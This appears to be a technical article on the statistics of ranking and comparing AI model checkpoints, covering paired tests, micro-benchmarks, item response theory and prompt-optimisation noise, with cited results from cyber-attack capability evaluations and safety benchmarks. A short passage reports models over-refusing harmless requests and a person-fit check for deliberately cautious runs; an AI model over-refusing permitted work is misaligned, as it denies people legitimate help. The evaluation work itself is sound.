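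Because q differs from pair to pair, the same test can detect a small gap in one comparison and miss a larger one in another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares pairs of methods on 200 questions about videos. Two methods of selecting video frames disagreed on 35 questions (17.5%), split 18 to 17, so the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power was 8.3 points. Other pairs disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, and a 3-point difference within those pairs was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point difference between frame-selection methods.

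Some of the disagreement between two variants comes from random variation between runs. In Miller's example, where the items' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs of the same checkpoint disagree on a third of the items. At that rate, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,040 items instead of 620.

Repeated runs help more when ranking two checkpoints than when estimating a single score, because pairing has already removed much of the between-item variance. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. If almost exactly the same items are hard for both checkpoints, nearly all the remaining noise comes from the runs, and repeating old items works almost as well as writing new ones. This does not apply to estimating either checkpoint's true rate.

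Pairing also requires testing both variants under the same conditions. In a small study of one model, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and the score on the school mathematics test rose from 23% to 57%.

### Showing that a new variant is not more capable

A relative capability assessment, like Anthropic's for Haiku 5.5, needs evidence that the new variant is no more capable than a model already judged safe enough. A result of no significant difference doesn't establish this, because most pairs of variants would get that result on a 40-task suite.

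Singh's answer is to declare a margin in advance and test whether the gap is provably smaller. If the true gap is zero, the number of items needed to rule out a gap larger than the margin m in one direction is

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × q/m²

With q at 20%, this takes about 495 items for a margin of 5 points and 3,090 for a margin of 2 points. Singh uses the formula to test for gaps in both directions, but 80% power then takes nearly 40% more items. Testing one direction is usually enough for a release decision, since the danger is that the new variant is more capable. If it is slightly more capable but within the margin, the developer needs more items than the formula gives.

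Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with an equivalence margin stated in advance or with published item-by-item results for the tasks it relied on.

### What small subsets of a benchmark can rank

The formulas give the number of items needed to rank one pair of models with a known rate of disagreement. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured directly how well small tests rank real models. They used stored results from up to 470 models on MMLU, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). In each of 50 trials, they selected items using the results of up to 300 models, then checked whether those items ranked other models in the same order as the full benchmark.

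They compared four ways of selecting items with random sampling:

- Anchor Points groups items on which models' confidence rises and falls together, and takes the central item of each group.
- tinyBenchmarks also takes central items, but groups them with item response theory, which the next section explains.
- Stratified sampling groups items by how confident models are on them, and draws at random from each group.
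- A diversity method spreads its choices as widely as possible over the different kinds of items.

Yauney and colleagues summarise each method by its *Minimum Detectable Ability Difference* (MDAD), the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which ranking them on the selected items puts the better one first at least 80% of the time. The table above uses the same 80% standard, but with true rates in place of full-benchmark scores.

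With 10 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Most methods needed much larger gaps. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

Careful selection lost its advantage as the tests grew. At about 250 items (200 on GPQA), random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could rank models 2 points apart. Anchor Points had been the best method with 10 items but was the worst with 1,000. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its groups of items had become too uneven. Nearly half the groups contained a single item, while the largest tenth held half of all the items, so some selected items represented very many others. Developers who can run 250 items might as well choose them at random, which needs no earlier results from other models.

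The results also agree reasonably well with the formula. On MMLU-Pro, random sampling had an MDAD of 6.6 points with 50 items and 4.4 points with 100, which is what the formula gives for models that disagree on roughly 30% of items. The ability to rank models didn't depend much on the particular questions. When Yauney and colleagues checked the rankings against a held-out half of each benchmark, the MDAD rose by at most half a point for items selected from the benchmark as a whole.

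Closely matched models were much harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of 5 points or more, and 51% of the pairs differed by no more than 5 points. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, which still left 21% of pairs too close to rank reliably. A small test still ranks many of these close pairs correctly, but less than 80% of the time.

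### Why a high rank correlation can mislead

Many earlier studies judged small tests by rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. One common version, Kendall's tau, is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs in the wrong order. It weights all pairs equally, and when the models vary widely in ability, most pairs are easy to rank.

Suppose 50 models fall into ten families of five, and models differ much more between families than within them. A test puts the families in the right order but orders the members of each family at random. Of the 1,225 pairs of models, 100 are within a family, and the test gets about 50 of those wrong. Its rank correlation is 0.92, yet it is no better than a coin toss for choosing between two members of the same family, such as two checkpoints of one model.

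Real models show the same pattern. Yauney and colleagues found that with 100 items from MMLU-Pro, the gap was too small to rank the models reliably in about a third of comparisons among models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, and in 7% of comparisons between small models and models of around 70 billion parameters.

The correlation also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. With 10 items, Anchor Points had a rank correlation of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, although its MDAD was 6 points on both. Scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so the GPQA comparisons probably included more pairs of models with similar scores.

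Smaller tests once looked sufficient partly because they were used to compare models that performed very differently. Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, found that fewer than 500 examples were often enough to tell models apart. Their eight models ranged from 3 billion to 540 billion parameters, and scores on one task ranged from 7 to 47. Their advice to pick the smallest test that ranks systems consistently is sound, but the developer has to check that consistency on variants as similar as the ones it will be choosing between.

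### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for two checkpoints of the same model on "The Last Ones", a dangerous-capability test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 and describes the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger.

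These attempts can't be paired, because nothing links the first attempt by one checkpoint to the first attempt by the other. Fisher's exact test suits such small unpaired samples. It holds the total fixed at nine successes in 20 attempts and calculates how often a random division of the attempts into two groups of ten would split the successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3, which is 37% of the time. For a p-value below 5%, the newer checkpoint would have had to succeed in at least 9 of its 10 attempts. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts per checkpoint to detect the difference with 80% power.

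AISI also had evidence from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint solved in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one never solved. AISI doesn't say how many attempts the earlier checkpoint made. If it also made ten, the p-value for that network alone is 21%, and an exact test that combines both networks gives about 7%. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the evidence falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance and comes from only two networks.

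Counting completed steps could make the comparison more precise, because it distinguishes a run that nearly succeeded from one that failed early. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But later steps depend on earlier ones, so an analyst should treat ten attempts as ten observations, not 320.

AISI's suite of shorter tasks did little to separate the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. When two models solve nearly every task, their results differ on very few, which leaves little basis for ranking them.

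Some decisions don't depend on which checkpoint is more capable. Both completed the attack several times, which is enough to show that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access. The ranking matters more if a developer wants to apply the earlier checkpoint's results to the newer one. With data this sparse, the developer can't rule out a large increase in capability and would do better to test the newer checkpoint itself.

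### Ranking many variants at once

Ten variants make 45 pairs to compare. If all ten were equally capable and the developer tested each pair at the 5% level, it would find about two false differences on average. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, deal with this by giving each model a confidence interval for its rank.

One method is to test every pair of variants in both directions, which makes 90 tests for ten variants, and apply Holm's correction. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 90, the next smallest with 5% divided by 89, and so on until a test fails. Counting the significant results then limits the ranks each variant can have. If a variant is significantly worse than three others, it can't rank higher than fourth, and if it is also significantly better than two others, it can't rank lower than eighth. *Prediction-Powered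 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same counting for rankings based on human feedback.

The developer can ask for 95% confidence in one variant's rank or in all the ranks together. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends the first for questions about a single model, such as whether it is among the top few, and the second when a decision depends on the order of several. In the earlier example with a 5-point gap and 20% disagreement, comparing one pair took 620 items. To meet the strictest level of the correction, the developer needs about 1,030 items to compare one variant with nine others, and about 1,330 to compare all ten with each other.

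The unit of analysis can matter even more than the correction. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on 57 subjects from MMLU, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted all 570,000 combinations of question and wording as separate observations, they could clearly distinguish the models. When they counted each subject as one observation, to judge how well the ranking would hold on new subjects, the rank intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth. On the virology questions alone, nearly all 15 models were indistinguishable.

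With very large samples, even differences too small to matter become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a chosen margin, such as 2 points, instead of whether it exceeds zero.

Sometimes the data do not support any ranking of the top systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items, and its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. At its 1% significance level, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but the best and worst of the five are only 2.8 points apart. A developer in that position could run more expensive tests on all five variants or choose among them on other grounds, such as cost.

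### Probabilities of order

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that one variant is better than another, which a significance test doesn't, but the developer has to accept its prior. In the 40-task example, the second checkpoint won five of the seven disagreements. If every possible share of wins was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the second checkpoint is better is 86%. This is compatible with the p-value of 45%, which is the chance of a split at least that uneven if the checkpoints were equal.

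The prior strongly affects the result when there are few disagreements. A developer who expects checkpoints to be closely matched might use a prior worth 40 earlier disagreements, split evenly, which would lower the probability to 67%. For the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, uniform priors on both success rates give a 90% probability that the newer one does better on "The Last Ones". These priors treat the two rates as independent, which is unrealistic for two checkpoints of the same model. A prior that gave more weight to similar rates would move the probability towards 50%, while one that gave more weight to improvement from further training would raise it.

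The method extends to many variants. The analyst draws thousands of sets of plausible true rates from the updated distributions and counts how often each variant comes first. If one variant has a 40% chance of being the best and three others have 20% each, a developer that tests only the leader has a 60% chance of missing the best variant. The prior should reflect how similar the variants are. Otherwise, the leader's estimated rate will tend to be too high, a bias that a later section covers.

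Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, used Bayesian probabilities to place new models among six older ones from OpenAI. The older models solved between 14% and 82% of a set of 50 questions, and the researchers ran each one ten times on every question to learn which questions separated strong models from weak ones. With 20 questions, the most likely position for each new model still had a probability of at least 65%. With 10 or fewer, it fell below 50%. Twenty questions were enough because the older models were far apart and the questions had been chosen to separate models, so the result gives little reason to expect that so few could rank checkpoints that differ by a few points.

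## Predicting a full test score from a few items

A developer that has tested many models on a benchmark knows which items most of them solve and which almost none do. When a new model attempts a few of those items, the earlier results help predict how it would do on the rest. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for human exams, makes this prediction from the test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty.

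### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The one-parameter model gives the chance of success as

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% and 12% on the other side.

The difficulties come from earlier models' results. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut that sets the average ability of the earlier models to zero and calculates each item's difficulty as b = log((1 − p)/p), where p is those models' average score on the item. An item that 73% of them solved has a difficulty of −1, and one that 12% solved has a difficulty of 2. The shortcut ignores differences in ability between the earlier models, which pulls the difficulties towards zero if those differences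 are large. A fuller fit chooses the difficulties that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, averaging over the abilities each earlier model might have.

Suppose the 40-task suite has ten tasks at each of the difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2. A new checkpoint attempts four tasks (one at −1, two at 0 and one at 1) and solves two. The best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number. At an ability of 0, the chances of solving the four tasks are 73%, 50%, 50% and 27%, which add up to 2, so the estimate is 0.

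To predict the full score, the developer adds the model's chances of success on the 36 untried tasks to its two successes. At an ability of 0, those chances add up to 14.2, so the predicted total is 16.2 out of 40, or 40%. The raw score of 50% was too high because the four tasks were easier than the suite as a whole.

An item's *Fisher information* measures how much its result helps to estimate ability. In the one-parameter model it is P(1 − P), which is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Here the total is 0.89 and the standard error is 1.06, so the 95% interval for ability runs from about −2.1 to 2.1. The predicted score therefore ranges from 14% to 74%. This range would be wider if it also allowed for luck on the untried tasks and errors in the difficulties.

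If the checkpoint had solved all four tasks, the best-fitting ability would be infinite. Analysts usually prevent this with a prior that treats the new model as a typical member of the earlier population. With a standard normal prior, the ability estimate is 1.09 and the predicted score is 64%.

### Items that separate models more sharply

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

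P = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, models with abilities of −1 and 1 solve it 12% and 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%. An item's information is now a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the model's probability of solving it. For a model of ability 0, the item with discrimination 2 therefore gives as much information as 16 items with discrimination 0.5.

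Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. This variation is a reason to choose items instead of drawing them at random.

### Fixed subsets, adaptive tests and cached answers

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) proposed fixed subsets of about 100 items. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, put the error of *tinyBenchmarks* in predicting performance at no more than 2%. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reproduced the procedure step by step. The analyst describes each item by the list of earlier models that solved it, sorts the items into 100 groups with similar lists, and keeps the item nearest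 the centre of each group, weighted by the group's share of the benchmark. The analyst then fits a two-parameter model with ten separate abilities to the earlier results. To evaluate a new model, the analyst tests it on only the 100 items and estimates its abilities with the item parameters held fixed.

A fixed subset gives weak and strong models the same items, including some far too hard or too easy for them. Adaptive testing, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied to language models, updates the ability estimate after each result and then chooses the unused item that is most informative at that estimate. In the 40-task example, with the standard normal prior, the test starts with a task of difficulty 0. If the checkpoint solves that task and another like it, the estimate rises to 0.67 and the next task has difficulty 1. If it fails that task, the estimate falls to 0.43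 and the test returns to difficulty 0.

Helm and colleagues instead use the stored answers of earlier models. They put the same few questions to the new model and convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. They use these numbers to measure how far apart the models' answers are, and a scaling method places each model in an eight-dimensional space that preserves these distances as well as possible. A linear regression fitted to the earlier models' positions and full scores then predicts the new model's full score from its position. Nobody has to mark the new answers, which is useful when marking needs an expert. The method requires all models to have answered the same questions, but *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) removes this restriction.

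Helm and colleagues tested the method on four tasks from HELM-Lite, a public suite of language-model tests, using results from up to 95 models. They predicted each model's score without using results from other models in its family, and averaged the errors over 1,024 random sets of questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points on medical exam questions (MedQA) and mathematics problems (MATH).

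| Method | MedQA, 1 question | MedQA, 16 | MedQA, 64 | MATH, 1 question | MATH, 16 | MATH, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of earlier models | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| New model's score on the sample | 42.9 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| One-parameter model | 38.4 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 31.1 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Regression on cached answers | 11.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

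With one medical question, the regression was only slightly better than guessing the average score of earlier models, so most of its accuracy came from that average, which does little to show whether a particular model is unusually capable. With 64 questions, the plain sample score was far better than the regression on MATH and nearly as good on MedQA.

The one-parameter model did badly on translation, where its error was still 12.8 points after 64 questions, against 2.0 for the sample score. This is probably because translations can score anywhere between 0 and 1, while the model is designed for successes and failures. Balkır and colleagues assume such scores follow a normal distribution with mean P and variance proportional to P(1 − P).

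### Chosen items against random items

Balkır and colleagues used their version to rank models adaptively on five datasets, with nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each of five rounds, they estimated difficulties from 17 models and ranked four others, using the equivalent of 20 items per model. The average Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.75 for adaptive testing, 0.71 for a fixed set of informative items and 0.62 for random items. Adaptive testing therefore put about one pair of models in eight in the wrong order, compared with about one in five for random items. The adaptive and fixed methods each came first in four of the nine combinations. Adaptive testing used only 2% of the items, but this doesn't count the work of collecting the earlier results, which the savings offset after roughly 70 new models.

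Two studies of safety benchmarks found that the advantage depends on the benchmark and the test size. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted two-parameter models to six benchmarks and ranked ten held-out models, averaging over at least 70 random splits. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' positions in the two rankings. For the first five benchmarks, the table uses the smallest test they tried at which adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90.

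| Benchmark | Items in full test | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing gained little on WMDP, which covers biology relevant to weapons and is the closest of these benchmarks to a test for a capability threshold. On AIR-Bench, adaptive testing's lead over random selection had narrowed to 0.94 against 0.93 by 38 items. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive testing had not reached it with over 3,000. This may be partly because only 19 models were available for fitting the SafetyBench items, although the same number was enough for a modest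 gain on WMDP.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used many more models (192) and repeatedly fitted the items on three quarters of them and tested on the rest. Ten adaptive items predicted full scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues may have seen no gain on HarmBench because they had fewer models, or because they compared rankings rather than measuring score error.

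*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared two rules for selecting items with random selection, using 12 models and 29,309 items. The first rule chose the items with the most information according to the fitted parameters, and the second did the same after averaging that information over the uncertainty in each item's difficulty. Testing both rules at five subset sizes from 50 to 1,000 items, with two scoring methods, gave 20 comparisons with random selection. Random items agreed better with the full ranking in 19 of them and were worse by 0.001 in the other. With 200 items scored by plain accuracy, Kendall's tau was 0.53 for the first rule, 0.77 for the second and 0.88 for random items.

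Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the target ranking, which came from the same fitted model and was therefore easy to recover from almost any subset. That explains why random items did well, but not why chosen items did worse. They probably did worse partly because an item can be informative at one ability level and useless at another. According to the fitted parameters, 88% of the items provided almost no information at the strongest model's ability level.

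Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, ran a broader comparison on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, using a tenth of the items gave an average score error of 3.2 points for random subsets and 3.3 for tinyBenchmarks. Random subsets were usually accurate but occasionally had large errors. To reduce that risk, Ling and colleagues drew many random subsets, ran a few cheap models on a pool of items, and kept the subset on which those models' scores best matched their scores on the pool. This lowered the average error to 2.7 points. Choosing items by information therefore seems worthwhile mainly for tests of a few dozen items or fewer, when results are available for many earlier models.

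### When earlier models are a poor guide

Item parameters are unreliable when they are estimated from too few earlier models. An item that happens to divide a handful of models perfectly appears to have very high discrimination, so selection rules tend to pick it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked them on the other. On the AdvBench safety benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) chose 32 tasks for testing computer-using agents, with results from only eight other agents available each time. Selection inspired by item response theory had an average error of 8.1 points, compared with 6.0 for random tasks and 5.1 for random tasks spread evenly over levels of difficulty.

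Different items may also be hard for a new model. Balkır and colleagues estimated item difficulties from OpenAI, Meta and Google models and used them to rank three models from other families. The fixed informative subset gave the correct order in five of the nine combinations, but on both versions of TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the order was closer to the reverse. A developer could not have detected this from the subset's scores. Adaptive testing had correlations of 0.57 and 0.87 in those two cases.

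For a capability threshold, the most important prediction failure occurs when the new model is stronger than every earlier one. Suppose a checkpoint's true ability in the 40-task example is 4, equivalent to a full score of 95%. It would solve all four trial tasks 91% of the time, and when it did, the standard normal prior would give a predicted score of 64%. A wider prior or harder tasks would help, but if no earlier model has solved a task, developers can't estimate its difficulty from the old results. The cached-answer method has a similar limit. If it predicts a score from the nearest earlier models, the prediction can't exceed the best of their scores. Helm and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because most people test models below the frontier, but developers apply capability thresholds mainly at the frontier.

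A single ability may also be the wrong way to describe a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance between models' safety abilities, and three factors explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off that a single safety ability would hide.

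Statistical models that estimate several abilities can help. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with one general ability and three narrower ones to the results of 55 AI models. After 16 adaptively chosen items, they predicted a new AI model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error below 7 points. The main analysis excluded reasoning models. Even a statistical model with several abilities would miss a skill that the chosen items don't test, such as one that comes from fine-tuning on virology.

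Developers can use *person-fit* statistics to flag a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prompted models to be unusually cautious and set the cutoff so that it would flag 10% of ordinary models. The check caught 90% of runs in which the caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, but only 35% of runs in which it applied to every item, because uniform caution looks much like a real difference in ability.

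### Accurate scores and correct rankings

A subset of test items can rank models well but misestimate their full-test scores. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected subsets of multilingual mathematics problems that ranked models almost exactly as the full test did, with a median rank correlation of 0.98. But accuracy on the selected items was about 6 points below the full score on average, and on selected MMLU items it was about 8 points above. Predicting the full score from the fitted item response model, or from a regression on earlier models' results, can correct for the selected items being harder or easier than the rest.

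A random subset can also be easier or harder than the full test, which shifts all the models' scores together. Suppose a developer draws 100 of 1,000 items for many models that each solve about half, and the results of any two models correlate at 0.8. By the formula of Ling and colleagues, the standard error of each score is 4.7 points, and the shared shift is typically 4.2 points. The standard error is only 3 points for the gap between two models, but 4.7 points for the gap between a model and a fixed threshold.

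Even a perfect prediction of the full score would have the full test's own error. If predictions of the score on a 40-task suite have a standard error of 5 points, and the suite's own standard error is 8 points, the resulting estimate of the model's true success rate has a standard error of about 9.4 points.

Close variants are also difficult, because a prediction that is accurate enough for most purposes may still be too coarse to separate them. In the one-parameter model, a difference of 0.2 in ability means a gap of about 5 percentage points on items of matching difficulty. Detecting that gap takes about 1,570 such items per variant if each variant answers separate items, as in the earlier calculation. About 390 per variant would be enough if every item had a discrimination of 2, but few benchmarks have that many highly discriminating items at the right difficulty.

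Balkır and colleagues' method reports a tie when it can't rank a pair of models with 95% confidence. It reported ties for 51% of pairs, although only 26% were tied on the full data. It ranked 99% of the remaining pairs correctly. On one TruthfulQA measure, where all the models were within 0.7 points of each other, it reported ties for 98% of pairs. The method is therefore useful for ruling out clearly weaker variants, but it will often leave several checkpoints of the same model unranked.

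Adaptive testing also reduces the benefit of pairing because it may give two variants different items. Running both on the same items may therefore be more efficient for checkpoints that rarely disagree.

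## Surrogate models fitted to small-batch scores

An item response model can predict a variant's score only after the variant has been tested on some items. Developers often also know the settings that produced a variant, such as the learning rate, the mix of training data or the wording of the prompt. If variants with similar settings have similar true rates, a surrogate model fitted to the scores of tested variants can predict the scores of untested ones.

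In *Bayesian optimization*, the developer uses these predictions to decide what to test next. They score a few variants on small random batches of items, fit a surrogate that predicts scores from settings, and use it to pick a promising new variant. They then score that variant, refit the surrogate with the new result, and repeat until the budget runs out.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule for choosing which variant to test next, which is to pick the one with the highest *expected improvement*. This is the average amount by which a variant would beat the best score so far, counting zero if it falls short. Suppose the best score is 50%. A variant with a predicted score of 51% and a standard deviation of 1 point has an expected improvement of 1.1 points. One with a predicted score of 50% and a standard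 deviation of 5 points has an expected improvement of 2.0 points, so the developer tests it first.

### How two common surrogates treat noise

A *Gaussian process* treats the true rates of all possible variants as draws from a joint normal distribution, in which variants with similar settings have strongly correlated rates. Its prediction for a new variant is

predicted score = m + kᵀ(K + e²I)⁻¹(y − m)

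Here m is the average true rate and y is the list of observed scores. K holds the covariances between the true rates of the tested variants, and k holds their covariances with the new variant's true rate. The noise term e²I, where e is the standard error of one batch score and I is the identity matrix, adds e² to each tested variant's variance.

Suppose the true rates average 45% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the one variant tested so far scored 55% on 25 items. The standard error is 10 points, so the Gaussian process treats most of the 10-point gap between this score and the average as luck. It keeps only 9/(9 + 100) of the gap, or about 8%, and predicts a true rate of 45.8%. With 400 items, it would keep 59% of the gap and predict 50.9%. If the developer wrongly set the noise term e to zero, the surrogate would reproduce the 55% exactly and steer the search towards similar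 settings.

The *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE) models the settings given the score, whereas a Gaussian process models the score given the settings (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*). TPE splits the tested variants into a high-scoring group and the rest, estimates how common each setting is in each group, and proposes settings that are much more common in the high-scoring group.

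TPE has no term for batch noise, so a variant that scores well by luck still lands in the high-scoring group. In the example with batches of 25 items, a variant in the top quarter by score has only about a 65% chance of being better than the median variant. TPE can still make progress because the same setting usually appears in many variants, and the noise in their scores tends to average out.

### MIPRO and the argument from noise tolerance

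MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) present in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, applies TPE to prompts. It is designed for pipelines that call a language model several times, for example to write a search query and then to answer a question. The procedure has three steps:

1. MIPRO runs training questions through the pipeline and keeps the successful runs as worked examples, which it groups into sets.
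2. A language model writes several candidate instructions for each stage of the pipeline.
3. TPE chooses an instruction and a set of examples for every stage. MIPRO scores the combination on a random minibatch of training questions and updates TPE with the result.

At regular intervals, MIPRO also takes the combination with the highest average minibatch score and evaluates it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination with the highest full-set score.

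Opsahl-Ong and colleagues justify using minibatches by writing that Bayesian optimization is "known for its robustness to noise". That describes Gaussian processes, which have an explicit noise term, better than the TPE that MIPRO uses. MIPRO also chooses which combinations to score in full by their raw averages, so the surrogate's smoothing doesn't make that choice more reliable. A combination tried once, on an easy minibatch, can rank above better ones tried several times.

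The experiments give the argument limited support. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared two ways of choosing worked examples, a TPE search with minibatches and a random search that scored every candidate in full, running each five times per task. On ScoNe, a test of reasoning about nested negation, the TPE search scored 77.4% and random search 75.4%. On two tasks that require searching Wikipedia, the TPE search led by 46.2% to 45.8% and by 37.6% to 37.2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even on ScoNe, random search did better on a separate development set of 500 examples, by 69.6% to 67.4%.

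These results suggest that minibatches did no serious harm, but they can't show that the surrogate helped. The two methods differed in both the surrogate and the batch size, and nobody tested random search with minibatches.

### How batch noise limits a ranking

The damage from noise depends on how much the variants really differ. Let s be the standard deviation of their true rates and e the standard error of a batch score. The correlation between batch scores and true rates is

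r = s/√(s² + e²)

If both follow normal distributions, the expected Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (2/π) × arcsin(r). The table uses variants that solve about half the items and whose true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Items per batch | Kendall's tau, a separate batch for each variant | Kendall's tau, the same batch for all variants |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
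| 100 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The last column assumes that any two variants disagree on 20% of items. When the variants share a batch, as in the earlier paired comparisons, only the items they disagree on add noise to their ranking, so e² falls to 0.2/(2 × the number of items).

With separate batches of 25, a developer who ranks variants by their scores puts about 41% of pairs in the wrong order, which is little better than guessing. If the variants' true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 3, tau would be 0.50 with the same batches. Small batches are therefore much more useful at the start of a search, when the variants differ widely, than at the end, when the remaining candidates are close to the best.

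### Testing more variants or using larger batches

When the total number of runs is fixed, larger batches mean fewer variants. Suppose a developer can do 1,000 runs, gives each variant its own random batch and picks the one with the highest score. The table shows how far the chosen variant's true rate would exceed the average variant's, in percentage points.

| Variants × items | True rates with a standard deviation of 3 points | True rates with a standard deviation of 10 points |
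|---|---|---|
| 100 × 10 | 1.4 | 13.4 |
| 40 × 25 | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| 20 × 50 | 2.2 | 15.2 |
| 10 × 100 | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 250 | 2.1 | 9.8 |

Testing about ten variants on 100 items each is the best of these options when the variants are close, but testing 20 to 40 variants on fewer items is better when they differ widely.

BudgetAPO, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, sets the batch size from the measured noise. It has no surrogate. A language model rewrites the current prompt, and the new version replaces the old one if it scores higher on the same fixed batch. To choose the batch size, BudgetAPO first runs the starting prompt on 16 items and measures σ, the standard deviation of the item scores. The batch size for a target standard error τ is then

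batch size = (σ/τ)²

BudgetAPO's default target is a standard error of 10 percentage points, and it limits batches to between 10 and 30 items. Scores on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, have a standard deviation of about 0.48, which gives a batch of 23. On StackEval, a test of following many instructions at once, the standard deviation is 0.23 and the formula gives 5, so BudgetAPO uses the minimum of 10. With 250 runs and two new prompts per step, batches of 10 leave enough runs for 11 steps, and batches of 25 for only 4.

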